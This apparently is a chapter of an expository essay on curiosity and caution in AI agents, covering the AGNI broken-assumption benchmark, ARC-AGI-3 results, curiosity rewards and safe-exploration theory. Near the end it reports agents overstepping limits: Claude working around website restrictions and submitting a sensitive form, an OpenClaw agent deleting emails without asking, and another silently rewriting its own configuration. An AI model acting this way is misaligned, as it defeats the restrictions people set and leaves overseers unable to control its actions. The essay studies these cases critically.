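A discovery can take little time, as one of the inexperienced agents showed in the tower test. It built two towers and concluded that it could not build more with twelve cubes. But it kept exploring, and when it threw the rock, new cubes appeared and it built five towers. The unlocked door is a similar case, because an agent finds it only if it keeps trying things after its first solution works.

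### Breaking one assumption

Eko's false notes were wrong from the start. For an agent at work, a more common problem is an assumption that used to be true. The software that Singh and colleagues built to create such cases, AGNI, works in five steps:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary task at a computer's command line several times. The task stays in the pool only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. The model examines the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as a writable folder.
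3. It proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions. A change can affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what the system permits or how the system responds.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes a new solution for it. The software keeps the change only if the new solution works and the old one fails.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task without being told about the change. At least one attempt must succeed, and successful attempts must show real adaptation rather than a way of cheating the test.

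Seven models attempted pairs of original and changed tasks from three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first on the original tasks and then on the changed ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
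| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks, and a model's score on the original tasks did not reliably predict how much worse it would do. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but twelve points lower on the changed ones.

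AGNI keeps only changes that break the old solution, so a routine software update might cause a much smaller drop. The selection also favours GPT-5.5, because a changed task enters the benchmark only if GPT-5.5 can solve it.

### Noticing is not the main problem

If agents fail because they never come across the change, a taste for the unfamiliar might help. Singh and colleagues tested what happens when the instructions disclose the change. They measured how much of the lost performance this restores:

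ρ = (disclosed − changed) / (original − changed)

Suppose an agent solves 90 percent of the original tasks, 60 percent of the changed ones, and 81 percent of the changed ones when it knows about the change. Then ρ is 21/30, or 70 percent. The actual average ρ was 72 percent, ranging from 59 to 82.

The agents' records suggest that they had not overlooked the change, since they used the altered part of the system in 91 to 99 percent of attempts. On the changed Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.5 recognised that something was different in 81 percent of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80 percent. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 79 percent of attempts and revised its approach in 78 percent, compared with 55 and 47 percent for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more often repeated what had just failed.

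A bonus for visiting unfamiliar places would do little about this, because the agents already encountered the change while doing the task. They needed to investigate its cause. More thinking between actions helped some of them. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 42 to 62 percent, but Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium.

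### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways. Each training set had 8,000 tasks, but the kind of task varied between sets. GRPO and ECHO are two reinforcement learning methods. The table gives success rates on Endless Terminals tasks held out from training.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
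| GRPO on 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| ECHO on the same 8,000 tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% |
| GRPO on 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| GRPO on 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of the same 4,000 | 59.8% | 29.5% |

Training with GRPO on ordinary tasks taught the model to do those tasks and little else. When half of the training tasks had something broken, its success rate on changed tasks was about two and a half times as high, and its success rate on the original tasks barely suffered. The model in the last row trained on only half as many different tasks as the one trained entirely on ordinary tasks, yet it did better on both measures. It seems to have learned more from a familiar task under changed conditions than it would have from another familiar kind of task.

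The gain partly carried over to TB-Lite, where success on changed tasks rose from 2.7 to 5.0 percent but remained low.

ECHO had no broken tasks to practise on, yet it came within a few points of the models that did, which complicates the case for altered environments. General competence can therefore raise success on changed tasks too, although the gap in success between original and changed tasks stayed much wider with ECHO. AGNI chose the changes, so none of these models sought out novelty.

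### Games without instructions

AGNI's agents always know their goal, but agents in the benchmark described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) also have to work out what the goal is. The player gets no instructions. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a cell. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine the rules the player has already discovered.

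The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. Under their practical test, two games probably have too much in common if each takes a 100-line program to solve but a single program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both. This test defines where a family of situations ends more exactly than most experiments do.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the challenge as one of "unknown unknowns". Because designers wrote the games' rules, the games can only approximate such unknowns. They are still a good approximation, since the games used for official scores are private and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones.

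An agent's score depends on how few actions it needs. If a strong human player finishes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the score for that level is roughly

(h/a)²

An agent that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 scores 25 percent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. An agent that tries everything at random therefore scores almost nothing. The benchmark includes a game only if at least two of ten human testers could finish it the first time they played it.

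In March 2026 the best score by a frontier model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 percent, GPT-5.4 0.2 percent and Grok-4.20 0.1 percent. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard set-up and 99.9 percent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

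TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. That score was on the adapted set-up. The model scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up, according to the Mowshowitz article that gives its ARC-AGI-2 score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the same set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

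### What the adapted set-up changes

The standard set-up carries forward only the notes a model writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long. It gives the model no hints about the games.

On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent with medium reasoning effort before each move and 62.7 percent with maximum effort. When its reasoning was preserved, it scored between 98 and 100 percent at every effort level from medium up. A model that has to work out the rules again from brief notes wastes actions, and more reasoning before each move only partly makes up for this.

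OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, with no change to its weights. Memory mattered similarly for LocoFormer, the walking policy of Liu and colleagues.

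ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into short lists of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state of play. Its approach looks like that of the planning agents that did well at altered Monopoly, except that no programmer wrote out the rules for it first.

### Could broad training be enough?

If ordinary pretraining and reasoning can produce an agent that masters unfamiliar games faster than most people, developers may not need to train agents to seek novelty. Too little is public about how the models were trained to tell whether ordinary pretraining and reasoning explain the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description general enough to fit almost any recent model. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, and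 expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Several results suggest that models had the ability before any released model scored well. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text puzzles, which kept most of the logic but removed the need to interpret a picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the real benchmark, cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. The comparison is crude, as *DiG-bench* acknowledges, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. The public games are also easier than the private ones. Even so, much of the failure in March seems to have come from trouble seeing the grid and remembering what had happened, rather than from an inability to explore.

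A second possibility is that developers trained their models on thousands of similar games. A model that has practised on a dense sample of possible puzzles has little left to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect that models were trained this way on the older, static puzzles. In a test of Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own colour code, although the prompt did not mention the benchmark or say which number stood for which colour.

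However, specialised preparation doesn't always carry over. When outside researchers wrote software to help models with a few of the public games, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without the software. The private games are meant to expose such narrow preparation, and a score of 100 percent on them would be hard to get from a handful of memorised tricks. A model could still get that score through broad practice on invented games, but this would be a success for varied experience, like that of the walking policies trained on thousands of different bodies.

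Small teams have also made progress with purpose-built systems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 percent, using an open-source system that runs offline. Such a score is weaker evidence of general preparation for the unexpected, because the developers knew what kind of test was coming.

When it first published the scores, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models can adapt only in domains where they have enough background knowledge and where a program can check their answers during training. Astra's results weaken this claim unless its training included similar games. In AGNI, however, GPT-5.5 lost 9 to 23 points when one assumption failed, even though it had broad pretraining, reasoning and a test built around tasks it could solve. Broad training produces agents that can learn strange new games, but they may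 still rely on old habits for too long in settings that seem familiar.

Broad pretraining is an alternative to an agent's own exploration, but it still depends on exploration by people, because the training text records what they found. Eko could run a controlled test because its model had been trained on descriptions of many such tests. A language model may benefit from other people's curiosity without particularly needing its own, like the adults to whom Liquin and Gopnik showed evidence gathered by children. Pretraining should help least in situations nobody has explored yet.

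### Bonuses for unusual answers

A developer who wants a language model to be curious can add a bonus during reinforcement learning, as with other agents, but has to decide what counts as unfamiliar. One method from 2025, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, rewards the model for responses with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model itself considered the words. For a response of n words (strictly, word fragments) with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, perplexity is

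(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A response has a perplexity of 2 if the model gave each word a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gave each word a probability of 0.1. The response with the higher perplexity earns a larger bonus. This bonus is meant to stop the model from settling too early on one way of answering.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object that this measures the wrong thing. The command to list the files in an unopened folder is predictable text, but its result may be new to the agent. A bizarre sentence about a familiar folder has high perplexity but gives the agent no new information. Raising the randomness of a model's choices, or generating a hundred answers and keeping the best, has the same limitation, because these methods vary the model's output without accounting for how the world will respond.

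They propose that an agent deserves to be called curious only if it does four things:

- It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.

An agent that also decides what to investigate is curious in a fuller, open-ended sense. For example, an agent studying a new material is sampling if it generates twenty varied hypotheses and tests them in any order, but it is being curious if it works out which experiment would best distinguish between them and runs that one first.

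The distinction is useful, but it does not justify Amayuelas and colleagues' conclusion that current language-model agents explore only stochastically. They acknowledge that a model's predictions can improve as its context fills up, but reply that the agent does not choose its actions for that purpose and loses the improvement when the context ends. But Eko's files survived thirty resets, and the agent that threw a cube while falling had predicted the result and chose the throw to test an explanation. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have beaten the median tester on 96 percent of levels without choosing informative moves. These are only signs of curiosity in their sense, since nobody measured whether the agents' predictions improved. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, one should conclude that curiosity has not been demonstrated.

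They suggest tests that could settle it. In one, the agent predicts the results of actions it hasn't tried, then makes observations and predicts again, while a control agent makes no observations. In another, the experimenter clears the agent's context and checks whether its predictions are still accurate, then deletes its files as well and checks again. The memory deletions in the Eko experiment come close to the second test, although that experiment measured success at goals rather than the accuracy of predictions.

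Defining curiosity more strictly would not tell us whether it makes an agent more robust. Unusual answers might help with an unfamiliar task for the same reason a varied repertoire helped a damaged robot, even if no one would call those answers curious.

### Do exploration rewards help with changed tasks?

Singh and colleagues tested exploration rewards directly. They first had Qwen3-8B label the purpose of each action as it worked: execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Training with these labels and a reward only for finishing the task raised success on changed tasks from 29.5 to 37.9 percent. They then added rewards for particular patterns of labelled actions. Success on changed tasks rose slightly to 38.8 percent with a reward for exploration and completion, and was 38.0 percent with one for recovering and verifying. A reward for what they call diagnosed exploration lowered success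 to 25.1 percent on changed tasks, and from 64.3 to 53.9 percent on the original tasks.

The rewards did change the mix of actions, but a model can learn to inspect and diagnose more often without getting better at either, which is a reason for caution about this kind of bonus. The result is weaker evidence about curiosity as Amayuelas and colleagues use the term, because the rewards depended on how the model labelled its actions rather than on how much it learned from them.

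A better reward would measure learning itself. Doing this for a language model is expensive if every observation requires retraining, so Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, ask whether the model's ability to learn from its context can take the place of retraining. The ideal reward is information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about the hidden rules of the world. They prove that rewarding surprise gives, on average,

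surprise = information gain + noise

The second term is the familiar television static.

Their alternative hides one observation from the model and measures how much worse its later predictions become. If the model gives a later result a probability of 0.8 with the observation and 0.4 without it, that result adds log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69, to the reward. Static adds nothing to the reward, because seeing one frame doesn't help the model predict the next.

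This reward is flawed too, because an agent can earn it without learning anything about how its world works. For example, a delivery robot that sees a parcel on its left earns a reward because the observation helps it predict that the parcel will still be there a moment later. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions can equal information gain in every world where one moment leads to the next.

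The method works better when each result depends only on the action and the hidden rule, as in a series of separate laboratory measurements. In that setting, the reward approaches the true information gain as the series gets longer, and the researchers used it to train policies that chose informative experiments. But the predictor must have trained on worlds from the same family as the one it is exploring. It can then help an agent quickly identify which known kind of world it is in. If the training didn't include that kind of world, the theory no longer guarantees that the reward measures learning.

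## When caution serves better than curiosity

Even a curiosity reward that measured learning perfectly would not account for the damage an experiment can cause. A delivery robot that drives onto a rotten bridge learns something about the bridge, but it may be destroyed before it can use that knowledge.

### One unfamiliar street

Suppose the robot's usual street lets it deliver 10 parcels a day. An unfamiliar street has a 20 percent chance of allowing 12 a day and an 80 percent chance of allowing only 5. The robot can try the new street for a day and go back if it is worse. Over T days, the usual street yields 10T parcels, while trying the new one yields on average

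0.2 × 12T + 0.8 × [5 + 10(T − 1)] = 10.4T − 4

Trying the street therefore pays if more than 10 days remain. With 100 days left, it gains 36 parcels on average.

Now suppose there is also a probability p, taken out of the 80 percent, that the new street destroys the robot before it delivers anything. This lowers the average by p(10T − 5). With 100 days left, the trial is worthwhile only if p is below 3.6 percent. With 1,000 days left, the limit rises only to just under 4 percent, because the robot's possible loss grows along with its possible gain. A long future is usually the best reason to explore, but here it barely raises the acceptable risk.

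A curious robot will also keep trying new streets. In this example, a 2 percent risk is worth taking once, but a robot that takes it every day has only a 13 percent chance of lasting 100 days.

These calculations also assume that somebody knows p. If nobody foresaw the danger, nobody knows p, and the robot can't estimate it by trying. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the problem with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result without a further assumption. The usual one is that the agent can recover from any error, which isn't true of errors such as a car crash.

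The calculation changes for a fleet of 100 robots that share what they learn, because one can try the street for all of them. Even if p is 5 percent, the expected loss from a wrecked robot is about 50 parcels, while the expected gain from finding a better street is about 3,900 parcels for the other 99 robots over the remaining 99 days. This is the reasoning behind diversify-and-filter, and it is sound if only a robot is at risk, but it doesn't apply if the robot might hit a pedestrian.

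### From safe practice to real streets

The obvious solution is to explore where errors can be undone. The six-legged robot that recovered from broken legs had tried almost all its strange gaits in simulation. Cloos and colleagues built an hourly reset into Eko's island, and when an agent threw its only ring into the sea, the next reset brought it back.

Whether a habit of exploring persists after deployment depends partly on what the engineer keeps. Keller and colleagues discarded the exploring policy and kept only the world model and the data, so the old policy's habits could not carry over directly to the new one. But if the engineer deploys the same network that was trained with the curiosity reward, switching off the reward doesn't remove the behaviour it produced. A simulated robot that restarts after every accident has also had little incentive to learn to distinguish a harmless puddle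 from a dangerous canal.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that a learned drive that serves an agent well in training can stop doing so when its surroundings change. Their example is human hunger, which helped our ancestors survive but now contributes to obesity in rich countries. The analogy makes it plausible that curiosity could outlast the conditions that made it safe, but we can't infer from it how often that happens in machines.

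An experiment could test whether robots trained with a curiosity reward keep a habit of approaching unfamiliar things after training ends. Researchers could train two policies on the same simulated experience, only one of them with a curiosity reward, and freeze both. They could then place an unfamiliar and visibly hazardous object near a robot running each policy and count how often the robot approaches it. If the curious policy approached more often, the habit would have carried over.

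### Stopping at the unfamiliar

A measure of unfamiliarity can support caution as well as curiosity. Random network distillation, for example, tends to give a larger error on unfamiliar observations. Instead of rewarding a robot for that error, an engineer could make the robot stop whenever the error passes a threshold.

Language-model agents can also judge for themselves when to stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* with 12 models on 144 tasks involving simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The user's instructions always left out something important. In one example, an agent had to give Alice Smith access for a delivery but could not be sure it had the right person.

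Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second said the agent could quit at any time, and the third told it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. The table gives safety scores for some of the models, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Quitting not mentioned | Quitting allowed | Told when to quit | Tasks it quit when told |
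|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% |

Across 12 models, permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average, while explicit instructions raised it by 0.40. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act". They also report that helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average. But it had averaged only about 1 out of 3 beforehand, so the agents were often giving up on tasks they would have done badly anyway.

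This is good evidence that a few sentences of instruction can make some agents safer when a request is ambiguous. But every task had something missing, so it doesn't show how often the same agents would abandon ordinary work. Another language model scored the results, and the tasks tested unclear instructions rather than changes in the environment.

Stopping also has limits. A bridge weakened by a flood may look the same as before, so a detector of unfamiliar images won't flag it. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance on a railway crossing. A robot that stops at every shared parcel locker will never learn to use one unless someone teaches it or lets it experiment.

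### Asking someone who knows

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help, such as a human driver ready to take over. The agent's score is the product of its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at each step, so small risks accumulate quickly. A robot that is 99.9 percent safe on each delivery has only a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 deliveries without a catastrophe.

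The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period minus the agent's own:

m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T − a₁ × a₂ × … × a_T

Here m and a are the probabilities for the mentor and the agent at each step. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average regret per step approach zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become rare. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total regret to approach zero.

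The agent needs to compare situations to decide when to ask the mentor. The theory assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the two situations are a distance d apart, reusing the action raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number. With L = 0.1 and d = 0.02, the added risk is at most 0.002.

The agent then works as follows:

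1. It keeps a collection of candidate policies, each with a weight, and usually picks one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have done something else.
3. Before following a policy's proposal, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If the nearest one on record is too far away, it asks.

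Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, no method lets an agent avoid catastrophe while rarely asking a mentor for help. For example, a road might have thousands of short sections, each with one safe lane, where knowing the safe lane in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next. An agent that asks in only a few sections has to guess in the others. In the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor never would.

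However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the usual sense, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor approach zero. The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It proves that an agent that starts with no knowledge and never gets a second chance can come close to the mentor's average reward while asking less and less often.

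The agent may become independent very slowly, though. If n numbers describe each situation, the 2024 bound on questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring other factors, the bound for a million steps is about 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. A real agent may need far fewer, because these bounds cover the worst case, but a camera image contains many more than ten numbers.

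A bigger limitation is that the guarantee compares the agent with a human mentor, who may be just as surprised by the event as the agent is and may not have time to answer. The agent also learns only what the mentor would do, so it can't count on discovering anything better. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can do better than its mentor. If the mentor takes only safe actions and occasionally takes the best one, the agent can work out which of those actions are best and eventually do as well as the best policy. The result assumes a limited number of possible situations and hypotheses.

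### Planning for the worst case

A robot with nobody to ask can choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that does this. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every possible world a probability, updates the probabilities as it observes more, and picks the action with the best average result. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some worlds without probabilities. It calculates each action's expected reward in each of those worlds and picks the action whose lowest expected reward is highest.

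For example, suppose one lever pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Nobody knows how the probabilities are set, and they may change at every pull. The agent picks the second lever because its worst case is 0.4 rather than 0.3.

The more informative experiment had two levers, one paying out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the better lever also occasionally cost the agent 1,000 points. The agent had to learn which lever was which, and the infra-Bayesian version did not assign a probability to its world being risky. The table compares this version with a Bayesian agent that always picked the action with the best expected result.

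| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case rule protected it from a badly mistaken expectation, but a Bayesian agent with the right expectation did equally well. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 99 times the Bayesian agent's, because it kept avoiding a good lever to guard against a trap that was rarely there.

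The test also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is handling events that nobody has listed. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a model of the risky world in advance, so it lacked only the probability of the trap. The rule can't guard against an event that is missing from every world the agent considers. Making the set of worlds very broad doesn't solve this, because if every action could conceivably be fatal, all of them have the same worst case and the rule no longer favours any.

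Within those limits, worst-case planning can work alongside exploration. The agent still learned by trial and error which lever gave rewards more often, and assumed the worst only about the trap. A delivery robot could experiment with routes while assuming the worst about ice on a canal. Someone would have to decide which questions an agent can settle by experiment and which call for pessimism.

### Creativity and control

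The methods above control one agent's next action. Open-ended learning raises another problem, because the designer doesn't choose what the process will produce. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who decides how to fund research. Complete freedom to investigate and publish would lead to many discoveries, possibly including new weapons. A central agency that assigned every topic and restricted what scientists could share might prevent some of the harm, but would also prevent much of the progress.

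Clune and Lehman helped develop several of the main methods of novelty seeking, so their criticism comes from within the field. They and Ecoffet make few firm recommendations and instead propose experiments. One is to copy an open-ended run partway through, continue the copies with different random numbers, and measure how far the results diverge. Another tests whether novelty search can find as many new policies as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. This is much harder than discarding the crashes afterwards, because the program has to identify a bad policy before running it.

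Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for concern in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, under which an observer who stops learning will always find a system's later products harder to predict. A safety check today therefore doesn't guarantee the safety of what the system produces next year. They add that speed, novelty and safety can't all be maximized at once.

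The point about safety checks is right, though unpredictable products aren't necessarily harmful. The trade-off is plausible but less well supported, because the paper gives examples of it rather than proof. One example is an agent built with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's accounts. The agent deleted emails after its software had dropped from working memory an instruction to ask first. The failure was serious, but the lost instruction caused it, not a search for novelty. In another report, which fits the argument better, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly routine that added new instructions to its own configuration, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

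The other half of the definition is more encouraging. An open-ended system must also be learnable, so an observer who keeps watching predicts better than one who stopped. This favours continuous monitoring over a single test before release, which is also what Sheth and colleagues recommend. Their proposals include:

- keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe;
- limiting how much more complex or novel each product may be than the last;
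- having cheap automatic monitors check everything and pass doubtful cases to people or more capable systems;
- confining consequential actions to a closed test environment until oversight improves.

Hughes and colleagues, who favour open-ended AI, expect that safe exploration methods from reinforcement learning and penalties for large side effects could help too. None of this shows that the safeguards work on an open-ended system. Some safeguards would also remove part of the benefit of seeking novelty. A robot that must stay close to known behaviour can try a slightly different gait, but may never find the unusual one that would work with a missing leg.

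### Obstacles that are there on purpose

Most experiments on unexpected change treat an obstacle as something to overcome. When Singh and colleagues made a folder read-only, for example, an agent adapted well if it found another place to write. But some obstacles exist because a person decided the agent should not go further.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what can happen when an agent treats the second kind like the first. The company found that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In another type of case, it submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much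 less severe than incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Some of these responses would count as successes by the usual measures of adaptation, because the agent met an obstacle, revised its plan and carried on with the task. A test that records only whether the agent finished can't show whether its workaround was permitted.

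The report doesn't show that curiosity was to blame. An agent that cares only about finishing its task also has a reason to get past an obstacle, and the cases include no comparison between more and less curious models. The cases do show that skill at getting around obstacles isn't enough. The agent also has to work out why the obstacle is there, and to stop or ask if it can't tell.

### The danger of a sheltered training

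Defenders of open-ended learning can reply that caution also depends on experience. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because its training included nothing like one. The robot failed because it had never learned that some objects are fragile, not because it sought out the vase. A robot that had broken thousands of simulated objects might have avoided the vase.

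*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes up Lehman and colleagues' argument from evolution and concludes that optimisation toward a goal is incomplete without open-ended search. On this view, removing open-ended search from training for safety could leave agents helpless against problems that nobody had defined. Plaut and colleagues favour caution, but they share the worry about unforeseen problems because they expect agents trained only in controlled settings to behave unpredictably outside them.

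Open-ended search can also find an agent's weaknesses before anyone relies on it, as Samvelyan's search did for simulated football. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit, but argue that a system able to adapt and discover can also fail in ways that are harder to foresee as it moves beyond what people have tested. A developer can get much of the benefit without the risk of a system that keeps changing in use by searching widely for failures in a simulator and then releasing an agent that no longer explores.

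The defenders' reply is a stronger case for surprises in training than for curiosity on real streets. The kind of surprise also matters. Singh and colleagues kept every altered task solvable, so an agent trained on them never met a change where it should have given up. Adding tasks that the agent should abandon or refer to a person would test whether it can learn both persistence and restraint.
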